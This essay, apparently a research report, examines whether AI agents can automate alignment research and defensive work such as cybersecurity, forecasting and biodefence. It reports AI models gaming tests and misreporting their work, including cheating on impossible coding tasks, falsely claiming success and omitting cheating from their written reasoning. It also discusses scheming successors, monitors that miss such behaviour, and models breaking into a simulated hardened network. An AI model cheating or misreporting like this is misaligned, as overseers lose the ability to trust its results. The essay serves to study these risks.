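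Critics object to a plan in which agents help write the safety cases for their own successors. Each case leads to an estimate of the probability that the successor is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These estimates have to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% chance of scheming is in fact scheming. Overconfidence in a successor's safety can lead the developer to release a misaligned system and then rely on it for the next assessment.

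Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices, which leaves researchers believing they have succeeded. They set aside the possibilities that scheming agents could sabotage alignment research or that researchers could fail to find any way of aligning the successor, in which case the researchers would at least know they had failed.

### From a proxy to a verdict

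Researchers cannot safely give a very capable system an opportunity to do serious harm to find out whether it would misuse it. They therefore measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, signals from probes, and results from weaker models with planted flaws. Someone then has to judge how much each result implies about the system the developer wants to release.

Suppose a probe detects 99% of the lies that researchers instruct a model to tell. To use this result as evidence about the model's successor, someone has to decide whether instructed lies produce the same activations as lies a model tells for its own ends, and whether a more capable model would represent lies the same way. More tests of the same kind on the current model wouldn't settle either question.

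Bowkis and colleagues call work without clear criteria for success "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but they reliably recognise one. Judging what a proxy implies is hard to supervise, and an agent trained on people's verdicts will learn their mistakes.

Work that seems routine also involves such judgements. A developer who delegates a behavioural audit to an agent lets it decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and which results to report prominently.

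Scientists have often misjudged evidence and later recovered. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong for decades did little harm. In alignment, researchers may discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, originally a note for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks in which researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and adjust. Better benchmarks can't fully replace this missing feedback, because some of it is dangerous to collect.

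The argument applies mainly to future systems. Bowkis and colleagues grant that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because their intentions are explicit in their reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive.

### Ten studies with one flaw in common

Even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly, people can combine the studies badly. Imagine that agents produce ten studies, each concluding that a new model is safe, and that each has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. Suppose also that a single sound study would be enough to justify the release. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten studies are wrong is

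0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If the errors fully coincide, the studies are either all right or all wrong, and the probability is 0.2, or one in five. This is about two million times higher, although each individual study is exactly as reliable as before.

A much weaker connection is enough to cause trouble. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies depend on the same false assumption and are therefore all wrong, and that their errors are otherwise independent. To keep each study's total risk at 0.2, the risk *q* without the shared flaw must satisfy

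0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.2

which gives *q* ≈ 0.16. The probability that all ten are wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

or one in twenty, and ten more studies of the same kind would hardly change it. The connection would also be difficult to notice. Two given studies would both be wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent, and a reviewer could only detect the difference by already knowing which studies were wrong.

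Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. Agents can also make the same mistakes because they share weights, training data and a training process. Human researchers share methods and biases too, but they aren't copies of one person. Agents will probably also produce far more studies than people could, so reviewers will have more connections between studies to find and less time to look for them.

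Some connections between papers are obvious, as when two use the same interpretability technique. Others may appear suddenly. For instance, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, the argument of every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

A developer could ask an agent to select the few most important studies, but would then have to trust the selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people much less to check. Each condensed version would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from it. However, if the original studies shared a mistake, a good condensed version would reproduce it. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but they can only map dependencies they have thought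 of. Using agents from several developers would probably remove some of the shared mistakes, though these agents also learn from much of the same text.

### Are AI's mistakes harder to catch than people's?

People's research contains undetected errors too, so the objection depends on whether automation would make the problem worse. One reason to expect that it would is that developers train agents to produce work people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name. Later agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

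Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work when they can't succeed honestly. But the developers caught these cases, so the figures are weaker evidence that misleading work will get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help.

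Automation also makes some errors easier to catch. An agent can rebuild an inexpensive experiment from its written description, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. This should expose faulty code and lucky results, but it won't reveal whether everyone has misunderstood what a result means.

### Replacing the judge with a benchmark

Chen and colleagues, who had Anthropic's AARs work on ten measured faults, consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate. They judged fixes by benchmarks chosen before the agents started, rather than by open-ended opinion, so an agent couldn't raise its score by writing a persuasive paper.

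Automated results are good evidence of whether a measured fault became less common on a given test, but deciding whether the model is now honest still requires judgement. The agents' fix for deception looked much better on the benchmarks than in the audits, and neither result shows how the model would behave in real use. The researchers discovered the difference only because they had judged a second kind of test worth running.

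Benchmarks also cannot measure failures that nobody knows about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one. They propose training a model on the records of earlier AI systems to forecast which failures will appear in the next generation. Researchers could score these forecasts against what happened, but only for failures that someone eventually found. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

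The two groups disagree less than it first appears. Chen and colleagues say their results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues describe raising scores on alignment metrics as something agents do at an early stage of automation. They expect more trouble once agents also invent the metrics, because a hidden flaw in a metric would affect every study that uses it.

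### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith thinks automation could help even with research that no benchmark can settle. He grants that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone must combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but he thinks automated experimenters could greatly improve the tools people use to make such judgements.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating work and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can check a colleague's calculation, but she also knows something about the colleague's skill and honesty. With AI, people could evaluate the work better by splitting it into smaller questions or having other systems debate it. They could learn about the process through interpretability and by studying how an agent's behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments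 on all these methods. Carlsmith also points out that the initial goal is fairly modest, since people would be evaluating research at the level of top human experts rather than that of a superintelligence.

Bowkis and colleagues also recommend research on these methods but are less confident that the methods will work. For example, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns enough to design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict those flawed results. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a model organism implies about the real system. The answers are also probabilities whose errors may be correlated, so whoever combines them faces the problem of the ten studies again.

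Researchers can test these methods on questions with known answers. They could give non-experts questions that normally only experts can answer, and measure how much a method helps. They could also give an agent the notes from a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Such experiments have clear scores, so current agents should be able to do much of the work, which supports Carlsmith's plan. But these experiments can't directly show that a method that raises novices to the level of experts will also help experts with questions nobody can yet answer.

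### Training agents on work that only experts can judge

Experts can judge work on some fuzzy research tasks, but they don't have time to grade all the examples that training requires. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied this problem by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Given a research proposal, the model had to describe the best initial experiment in about 1,000 words. They trained it on about 300 proposals from two training programmes for AI safety researchers and tested it on 60 others.

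A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan and scored it. Training Haiku directly on these scores raised them by 18 points, but this can take on the order of 100,000 graded plans. Ye and Benton therefore had a second copy of Haiku do most of the grading. Without help from the expert, this grader was useful only at first. Within a few hundred training steps, Haiku was learning to get high scores from the grader while the expert's scores fell.

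The remedy was to keep updating the grader with the expert's comments on recent plans. The table shows how much of the 18-point improvement each method achieved.

| Method | Improvement recovered | Use of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku grades with a basic prompt | 39% | Only to detect when the plans get worse |
| The expert's comments improve the writer's instructions, without training | 25% | Hundreds to thousands of gradings |
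| The grader follows a rubric based on the expert's comments | About 35% | About 30 times fewer gradings than direct training |
| The grader is fine-tuned on the expert's reports | 100% | About 10 times fewer gradings than direct training |

Fine-tuning the grader clearly worked, while the rubrics did no better than a basic prompt. The written comments seem important, because in a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores became unreliable much sooner.

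Grading a tenth as many plans is still a lot of work for people. Of the two successful versions, the one that needed less grading started with about 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 at each update. If a person needed half an hour per plan, the first batch alone would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

It is also unclear whether the plans became better or only more appealing to Opus, because the test didn't involve carrying them out. Haiku and Opus are both Claude models, so Opus's preferences may have been easier for Haiku to learn than a human expert's. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a model as the expert is a simplification, and they deliberately study tasks that people can still judge. Their method gets more use out of an expert's good judgement, but it doesn't help when the expert is wrong, which is the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

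### How often agents cheat

Agents that aren't scheming may still cheat to get a better score, and some cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

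At these rates, 200 experiments with similar opportunities to cheat would produce about two dishonest results from GPT-6.2 Astra, eight from either Claude model and 126 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team could perhaps investigate two bad results, but 126 would make the whole set useless. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work.

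The exact rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, and the next most honest model had 39%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini. Gray Swan's test also found large differences between models and high rates for some Grok and Gemini models, but it placed four OpenAI models ahead of Opus 5.5. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a research agent based on one ranking.

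AISI found a narrower range when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter a great deal, in which case developers can reduce cheating by changing how they train models.

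Detecting the cheating is harder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked, described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2.4% rate that Chen and colleagues measured among the AARs, because their monitor relied partly on written reasoning. AISI says successful cheating is especially dangerous in AI safety research because it is hard to verify whether the work has succeeded.

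A low cheating rate reduces one source of bad evidence. But an honest agent can still misinterpret a proxy, and ten copies of it may all make the same mistake.

### Easy to automate, but not enough

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment experiments is not enough to establish that a system is safe. The plan they criticise begins with agents that write code, run experiments and design evaluations. Their argument assumes that this step succeeds, so it is compatible with the experiments being easy to automate. If anything, the problem gets worse as automation gets easier, because results accumulate faster than people can judge them.

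If empirical research includes deciding what a result implies about future systems, their argument does count against the claim that it is easy to automate. Cotton-Barratt's boundary avoids much of this difficulty by leaving the design of metrics to conceptual researchers, but someone still has to do that conceptual work.

The objection also matters less for results that people can check directly. If an agent reports a jailbreak, a person can try the prompt, so it makes little difference how the agent found it or whether other agents share its biases. But when an agent reports that it looked for deception and found none, people have to trust its choice of tests and its reading of the transcripts. Developers can therefore use agents to find faults long before they can rely on agents to certify that a model has none.

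## Whether defensive uses of AI need less capability

In defensive uses of AI too, finding faults falls short of certifying that none remain. An agent that finds a hole in a hospital's software has done something useful, but the hospital is no safer until someone closes the hole, and the next search may find another. Whether AI can do defensive work before it can do alignment research therefore depends on the defensive use and on what counts as success.

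### What the published plans say about order

Carlsmith uses the phrase "AI for AI safety" to cover alignment research, hardening the world against attack, evaluating risks, restraining AI development, and enhancing human labour, for example by emulating human brains on computers. He is less worried about how to evaluate the work in many of the areas outside alignment research, because he thinks conceptual alignment research is unusually hard to judge. He gives forecasting, cybersecurity, and better on-chip mechanisms for monitoring computing power as easier cases. He thinks risk evaluation may be an exception, since it overlaps heavily with alignment research.

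This claim is about how easily people can check the work, which can be very different from how capable an AI must be to do it. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians have failed to find one for 167 years. Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could do alignment research at the level of top human experts. If so, AI could do this research before a loss of control happened, but defensive uses might become possible even earlier.

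Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, sorts useful AI applications by what they help people do. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people see problems coming. Coordination tools help them negotiate agreements and verify that others keep to them. Risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers and include information security, monitoring for pandemic pathogens and automated safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't say that alignment research will come later than the other applications they list.

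They want each remedy to arrive before the danger it addresses. For example, they would want systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA to work before AI can help a malicious person design a virus. They also think people can change the order in which applications arrive. Extra effort might bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, because investors already pursue them, but it might bring a neglected one forward by many months or even years. During rapid progress, even a small speedup could be enough for the remedy to arrive before the danger.

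In another well-known plan, a cautious company expects to build very powerful AI before its rivals. It works on alignment first, partly with the help of deliberately limited AI systems. Once it is confident that its systems are safe, it deploys them to patch security holes, watch for dangerous AI projects and monitor agreements between developers. The plan puts alignment research before most defensive uses for reasons of trust rather than capability, since a misaligned system would be dangerous in either role.

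Cotra argues on the 80,000 Hours podcast that misaligned AI would be a problem for other defensive work as well as for alignment research. An AI that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon has a reason to do bad work on biodefence. It also wouldn't want people to reason more clearly, because they might then notice that it was misaligned. The need to trust an AI therefore gives no general reason to expect defensive uses to come first.

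Of these writers, only Carlsmith suggests that a defensive use might require less capability than alignment research, in his "maybe" about coordination.

### Why some skills may lag

Cotra recorded that interview in October 2025. She thinks AI helps less with work that is further from machine learning. If she's right, much of safety research would benefit before tools for negotiation or better collective reasoning, which is almost the opposite of the assumed order.

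She attributes this to feedback. Developers can train a model on whether its code ran, which is quick to check and hard to fake. They can also train a model to write plans that people like, since a person can read and approve a white paper in an afternoon. Training a model to carry out a year-long plan with thousands of people and robots is much harder, because the result takes so long to arrive. AI might therefore design good protective equipment but be little help in manufacturing ten billion units.

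Other writers on when to hand decisions over to AI draw the boundary in a similar place. They class negotiation with rivals and governments, threat modelling, and judging whether a model is safe to deploy as conceptual work that people struggle to check. They expect companies to neglect this work in favour of AI research, for which it is easier to build training tasks. On this view, the important division is between conceptual work that is hard to check and work that is easier to check, and both alignment research and defence include some of each.

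Cotra and Carlsmith compare forecasting with different kinds of work. Cotra fears that epistemic tools will lag behind experiments in machine learning, while Carlsmith considers forecasting easier to evaluate than other work, mainly conceptual alignment research. Both could be right if forecasting falls between those two kinds of work.

Cotra describes an unlucky case in which AI becomes extremely good at one narrow part of capabilities research, such as making future models learn from less data, and at nothing else. Such a system wouldn't help even with the safety research closest to its own work in machine learning. In the luckier case, which she thinks is more usual, people could use AI that is good at AI research to fill the gaps, for instance by training a model that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy. The lag might then be short, provided someone chose to use computing power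 that way.

### Three thresholds

Progress in using AI for cybersecurity or alignment research is better described by three thresholds than by a single date. AI output is useful once people get more done with it than without it, even if they must check everything. It is reliable enough once people can reasonably act on it without redoing the work. It is adopted widely enough once enough of the right people use it to change the risk. A use can pass these thresholds years apart, and it can pass the third without the second if people adopt a tool before it is reliable.

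### Finding and fixing software flaws

Cybersecurity is the defensive use closest to software engineering, and AI already produces useful work there. *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* (Infosecurity Magazine, December 2025) reported that Aardvark, an OpenAI agent that scans code and proposes patches, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects. By June 2026, a director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said that AI found flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*).

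*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives the best description of such work. For a month, teams from nine British government organisations met every week to search their published code with frontier models. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding. The findings included ways to bypass a login, expose data or run code on someone else's machine, though the teams already knew about some and had other protections in place. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited one.

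In one case, an outsider could have taken over part of the system behind an important digital service by posting a comment. The service used an automated workflow that copied text from comments on proposed code changes into a command, then ran the command. A comment with the right instructions could have given an attacker the workflow's access keys, which might have let the attacker approve further changes. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered proposed code changes but not comments on them.

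One team passed each codebase through six agents in turn, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line of the result. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that a well-structured process mattered more than the choice of model, and that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them. Every real flaw still had to be prioritised, and its patch written and reviewed, in the usual way.

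Human checking can also cost more than running the models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform. Having a coding agent read the source code was the easiest method to set up. It produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which. This method took more human time than any other.

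Agents that tried to break into the platform gave better results. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model chained five steps into an attack that reached other users' data. The attack cost less than £150, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. Running an attack largely shows whether it works, as with a jailbreak. AISI's exercise also showed a gap in automated defence. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, although a more advanced monitoring system detected some of it.

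### Breaking into a hardened network

AI has improved at cyberattacks faster than experts expected. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

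The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a computer with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator. The models designed experiments to test hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

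GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of that result.

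The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without having to break in first. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this starting position as "assumed compromise".

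In another respect, the test may have been harder than reality. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports an NCSC official's comment that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The official also said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

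Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The increase is large, but a model that breaks into one simulated network every time can still fail on most hard targets.

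### Why attack skill is not yet defence

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Suppose a network has ten flaws and both sides use the same model, which has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in a single run. The defender goes first and fixes everything the model finds. The attacker can then use a particular flaw only if the defender's run missed it and the attacker's run finds it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that the attacker finds at least one open flaw is

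1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

If the defender runs the model five times first, it misses any given flaw only about 3% of the time, and the attacker's chance falls to about 15%. So the same skill can work well for defence if defenders start early and search repeatedly. The example assumes that each run is independent. If the model always misses the same flaws, an attacker using that model will miss them too. Shared blind spots make a collection of safety studies less trustworthy, but here they would help the defender, at least until attackers get a better model.

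All this depends on the defender fixing what the model finds. A fix can break a service that people rely on, so someone has to test it, and some old systems can't take patches at all. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. An NCSC official conceded that none of this advice is new, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Many organisations had not followed it before AI made it urgent.

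Defenders also have limited time. Companies can restrict access to their strongest models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and the gap had since narrowed. Those measurements predate the latest jump in ability, which open-weight models may take longer to match. But if the lag is well under a year, most organisations would have to find and fix security flaws faster than they usually do.

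Alignment researchers have an easier task than defenders in one respect. When an AAR trains sycophancy out of a small model, nobody is searching for remaining sycophancy to exploit. But research on jailbreaks and scheming does share the defender's problem, because users search for jailbreaks and a scheming model might look for gaps in the tests.

### Forecasting

The remaining uses are further from software, and checking the work matters more there than writing code. Forecasting is the easiest of them to grade. A common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, then

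Brier score = (p − o)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On questions that resolve soon, forecasting is therefore outcome-gradable, and developers can train models on it much as they train them on code.

The forecasts that matter most for safety are harder to grade. Forethought hopes for good predictions of new technologies and their strategic consequences, but few such questions resolve quickly. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance when the true chance is 3%. There is about a 19% probability that at most one happens, which would make the AI look well calibrated even though it underestimated the danger threefold. So even if an AI is very good at predicting next month's elections, we may not know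 how far to trust its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

People find such questions hard too, as AISI's prediction about Zero Energy shows, so an AI forecaster might be useful without being very accurate. Cotra helped fund a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records) who answer detailed questions about AI progress over periods of six months to several years. Their answers could give AI forecasters a baseline. An AI could also update its estimates every hour, which would be useful in a crisis even if each estimate were no better than an expert's.

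Forecasting and empirical alignment research have much the same weakness. In both, an AI can score well on cases with known answers, but someone must then judge whether its skill extends to the cases that matter.

### Negotiation support

Coordination best supports Carlsmith's "maybe", because some tools that help with it need almost no intelligence. Suppose two AI companies would both agree to pause, but neither wants to reveal its limits. One privately tells a trusted tool that it would accept a pause of two to six months, and the other says four to nine. The tool finds that the ranges overlap between four and six months and proposes five, which a spreadsheet could also do.

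The difficulty is that each company must trust the tool not to leak its limits or favour the side that built it, and must trust the other company to stop. Forethought suggests that AI could help with this too, by processing private information confidentially or by acting as an arms inspector that reveals only the violation it was looking for. Both sides would then need convincing evidence of how the inspector behaves. If the inspector were built on a language model, alignment researchers would have to supply much of that evidence, so this defensive use could depend on progress in alignment.

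More ambitious negotiation tools would explore thousands of possible agreements and predict how each coalition would react. It would be hard to tell whether they worked, because nobody knows whether successful talks missed a better deal, or whether failed talks had any deal to find. This makes such tools difficult to train on results, which is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would invest in benchmarks for them. They also warn that better coordination could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats.

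Negotiation support might therefore produce useful drafts early but become dependable much later. Every party to a negotiation must also agree to its use, whereas an alignment researcher can start using an agent without a rival's permission.

### Biodefence

Biodefence combines work on computers with slow physical work. Cotra describes a plan to detect new pathogens quickly, develop vaccines and treatments as soon as one appears, and expand production of protective equipment and cleanrooms. Forethought adds software that screens synthetic DNA orders for known dangers.

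AI's general knowledge of biology is already strong. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 statement by Britain's science ministry (DSIT), says that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. These abilities are not evidence of better biodefence, because a novice who can do more in a laboratory might be making a vaccine or a virus, and someone planning an attack needs to succeed only once.

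Screening and surveillance are largely software problems, so useful systems could arrive early. Dependable ones are harder to build because outbreaks are rare. Suppose an AI checks samples from 1,000 sewage sites every day and raises false alarms at 1% of them. Health officials would get ten false alarms a day, and after a few weeks they might investigate more slowly. As with the reports on AISI's source code, a large number of findings would create work for the few people able to judge them.

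When AI first becomes good at dangerous work, it may still be of little help in building the stockpiles that Cotra gives as an example of protection against it. Robots could eventually run the factories, but that would require another advance. Survey respondents reported that AI had low value in wet laboratories, which suggests that physical work is already slower to change, though the survey covered research, not manufacturing.

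This seems to be the clearest exception to the assumed ordering. An agent can train and test a small model in an afternoon, while a country that lacks masks has to make, ship and store them.

### Where each use falls

The table compares empirical alignment research and the defensive uses on the three thresholds. The entries for alignment and cybersecurity draw on trials with real agents. The others are judgements based mainly on how people can check the work and who would need to use it.

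| Use | Useful output | Reliable enough to lean on | Adoption at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical alignment research | Yes, when people supply the measures | For faults that people can reproduce, but not for a verdict that a model is safe | Under way inside leading developers, where a few decisions affect many users |
| Finding software flaws | Yes, at low cost | For attacks that demonstrably work, but not for a clean report | Early, and eventually needed by almost every organisation |
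| Fixing flaws and stopping intrusions | Partly | Not without human review | Early, and slowed by old systems and the risk of breaking services |
| Forecasting | Plausible now for questions that resolve soon | Doubtful for rare or unprecedented events | Easy to distribute, but decision-makers have to trust it |
| Negotiation support | Plausible now for drafting and finding overlaps | Doubtful, since each side needs proof that the tool is fair | Requires every party's consent |
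| Biological screening and surveillance | Plausible early | Depends on a very low rate of false alarms | Requires laboratories, DNA suppliers and health agencies to take part |
| Protective equipment and vaccine stockpiles | Help with design and planning | Depends on physical tests and factories | Slow, whatever the quality of the AI |

AI needs about as much capability to be useful at finding software flaws as at running alignment experiments, so the assumption that defensive uses need less doesn't hold there. Both tasks involve code and give quick feedback, and agents already do them cheaply. Zero Energy required longer independent work than most alignment experiments that agents have done, but the models had one clear goal in attacking a network. AI will probably be useful for alignment experiments before it can help build a physical stockpile or advise on a difficult negotiation, as Cotra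 expects. Simple forecasting and coordination tools could be useful as early as alignment experiments or finding software flaws, so alignment experiments don't come before every defensive use.

The gap between uses is smaller when people have to rely on the output. Jailbreaks and break-ins are both easy to demonstrate, but it is hard to show that none is possible. Cybersecurity still has an advantage, because defenders can hire someone to attack the real system and learn from a failure. Alignment researchers have no equally safe way to test whether a very powerful AI would seize control. If people want a dependable verdict, the assumed ordering may therefore hold for cybersecurity, but because safe tests are available, not because defence takes less capability.

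Alignment research is easier to put into practice than cyber defence, mainly because fewer organisations have to adopt it, not because of AI's abilities. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and Anthropic already uses automated audits on every new Claude model. Cyber defence has to reach hospitals, councils and small firms, including some that ignored the same advice when it came from people. This advantage is weaker for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can undo its developer's safety training.

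People can change parts of this order. A developer whose agents are good at AI research could use them to build training tasks for negotiation or pathogen surveillance. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think others should start collecting the data and designing the measures now.
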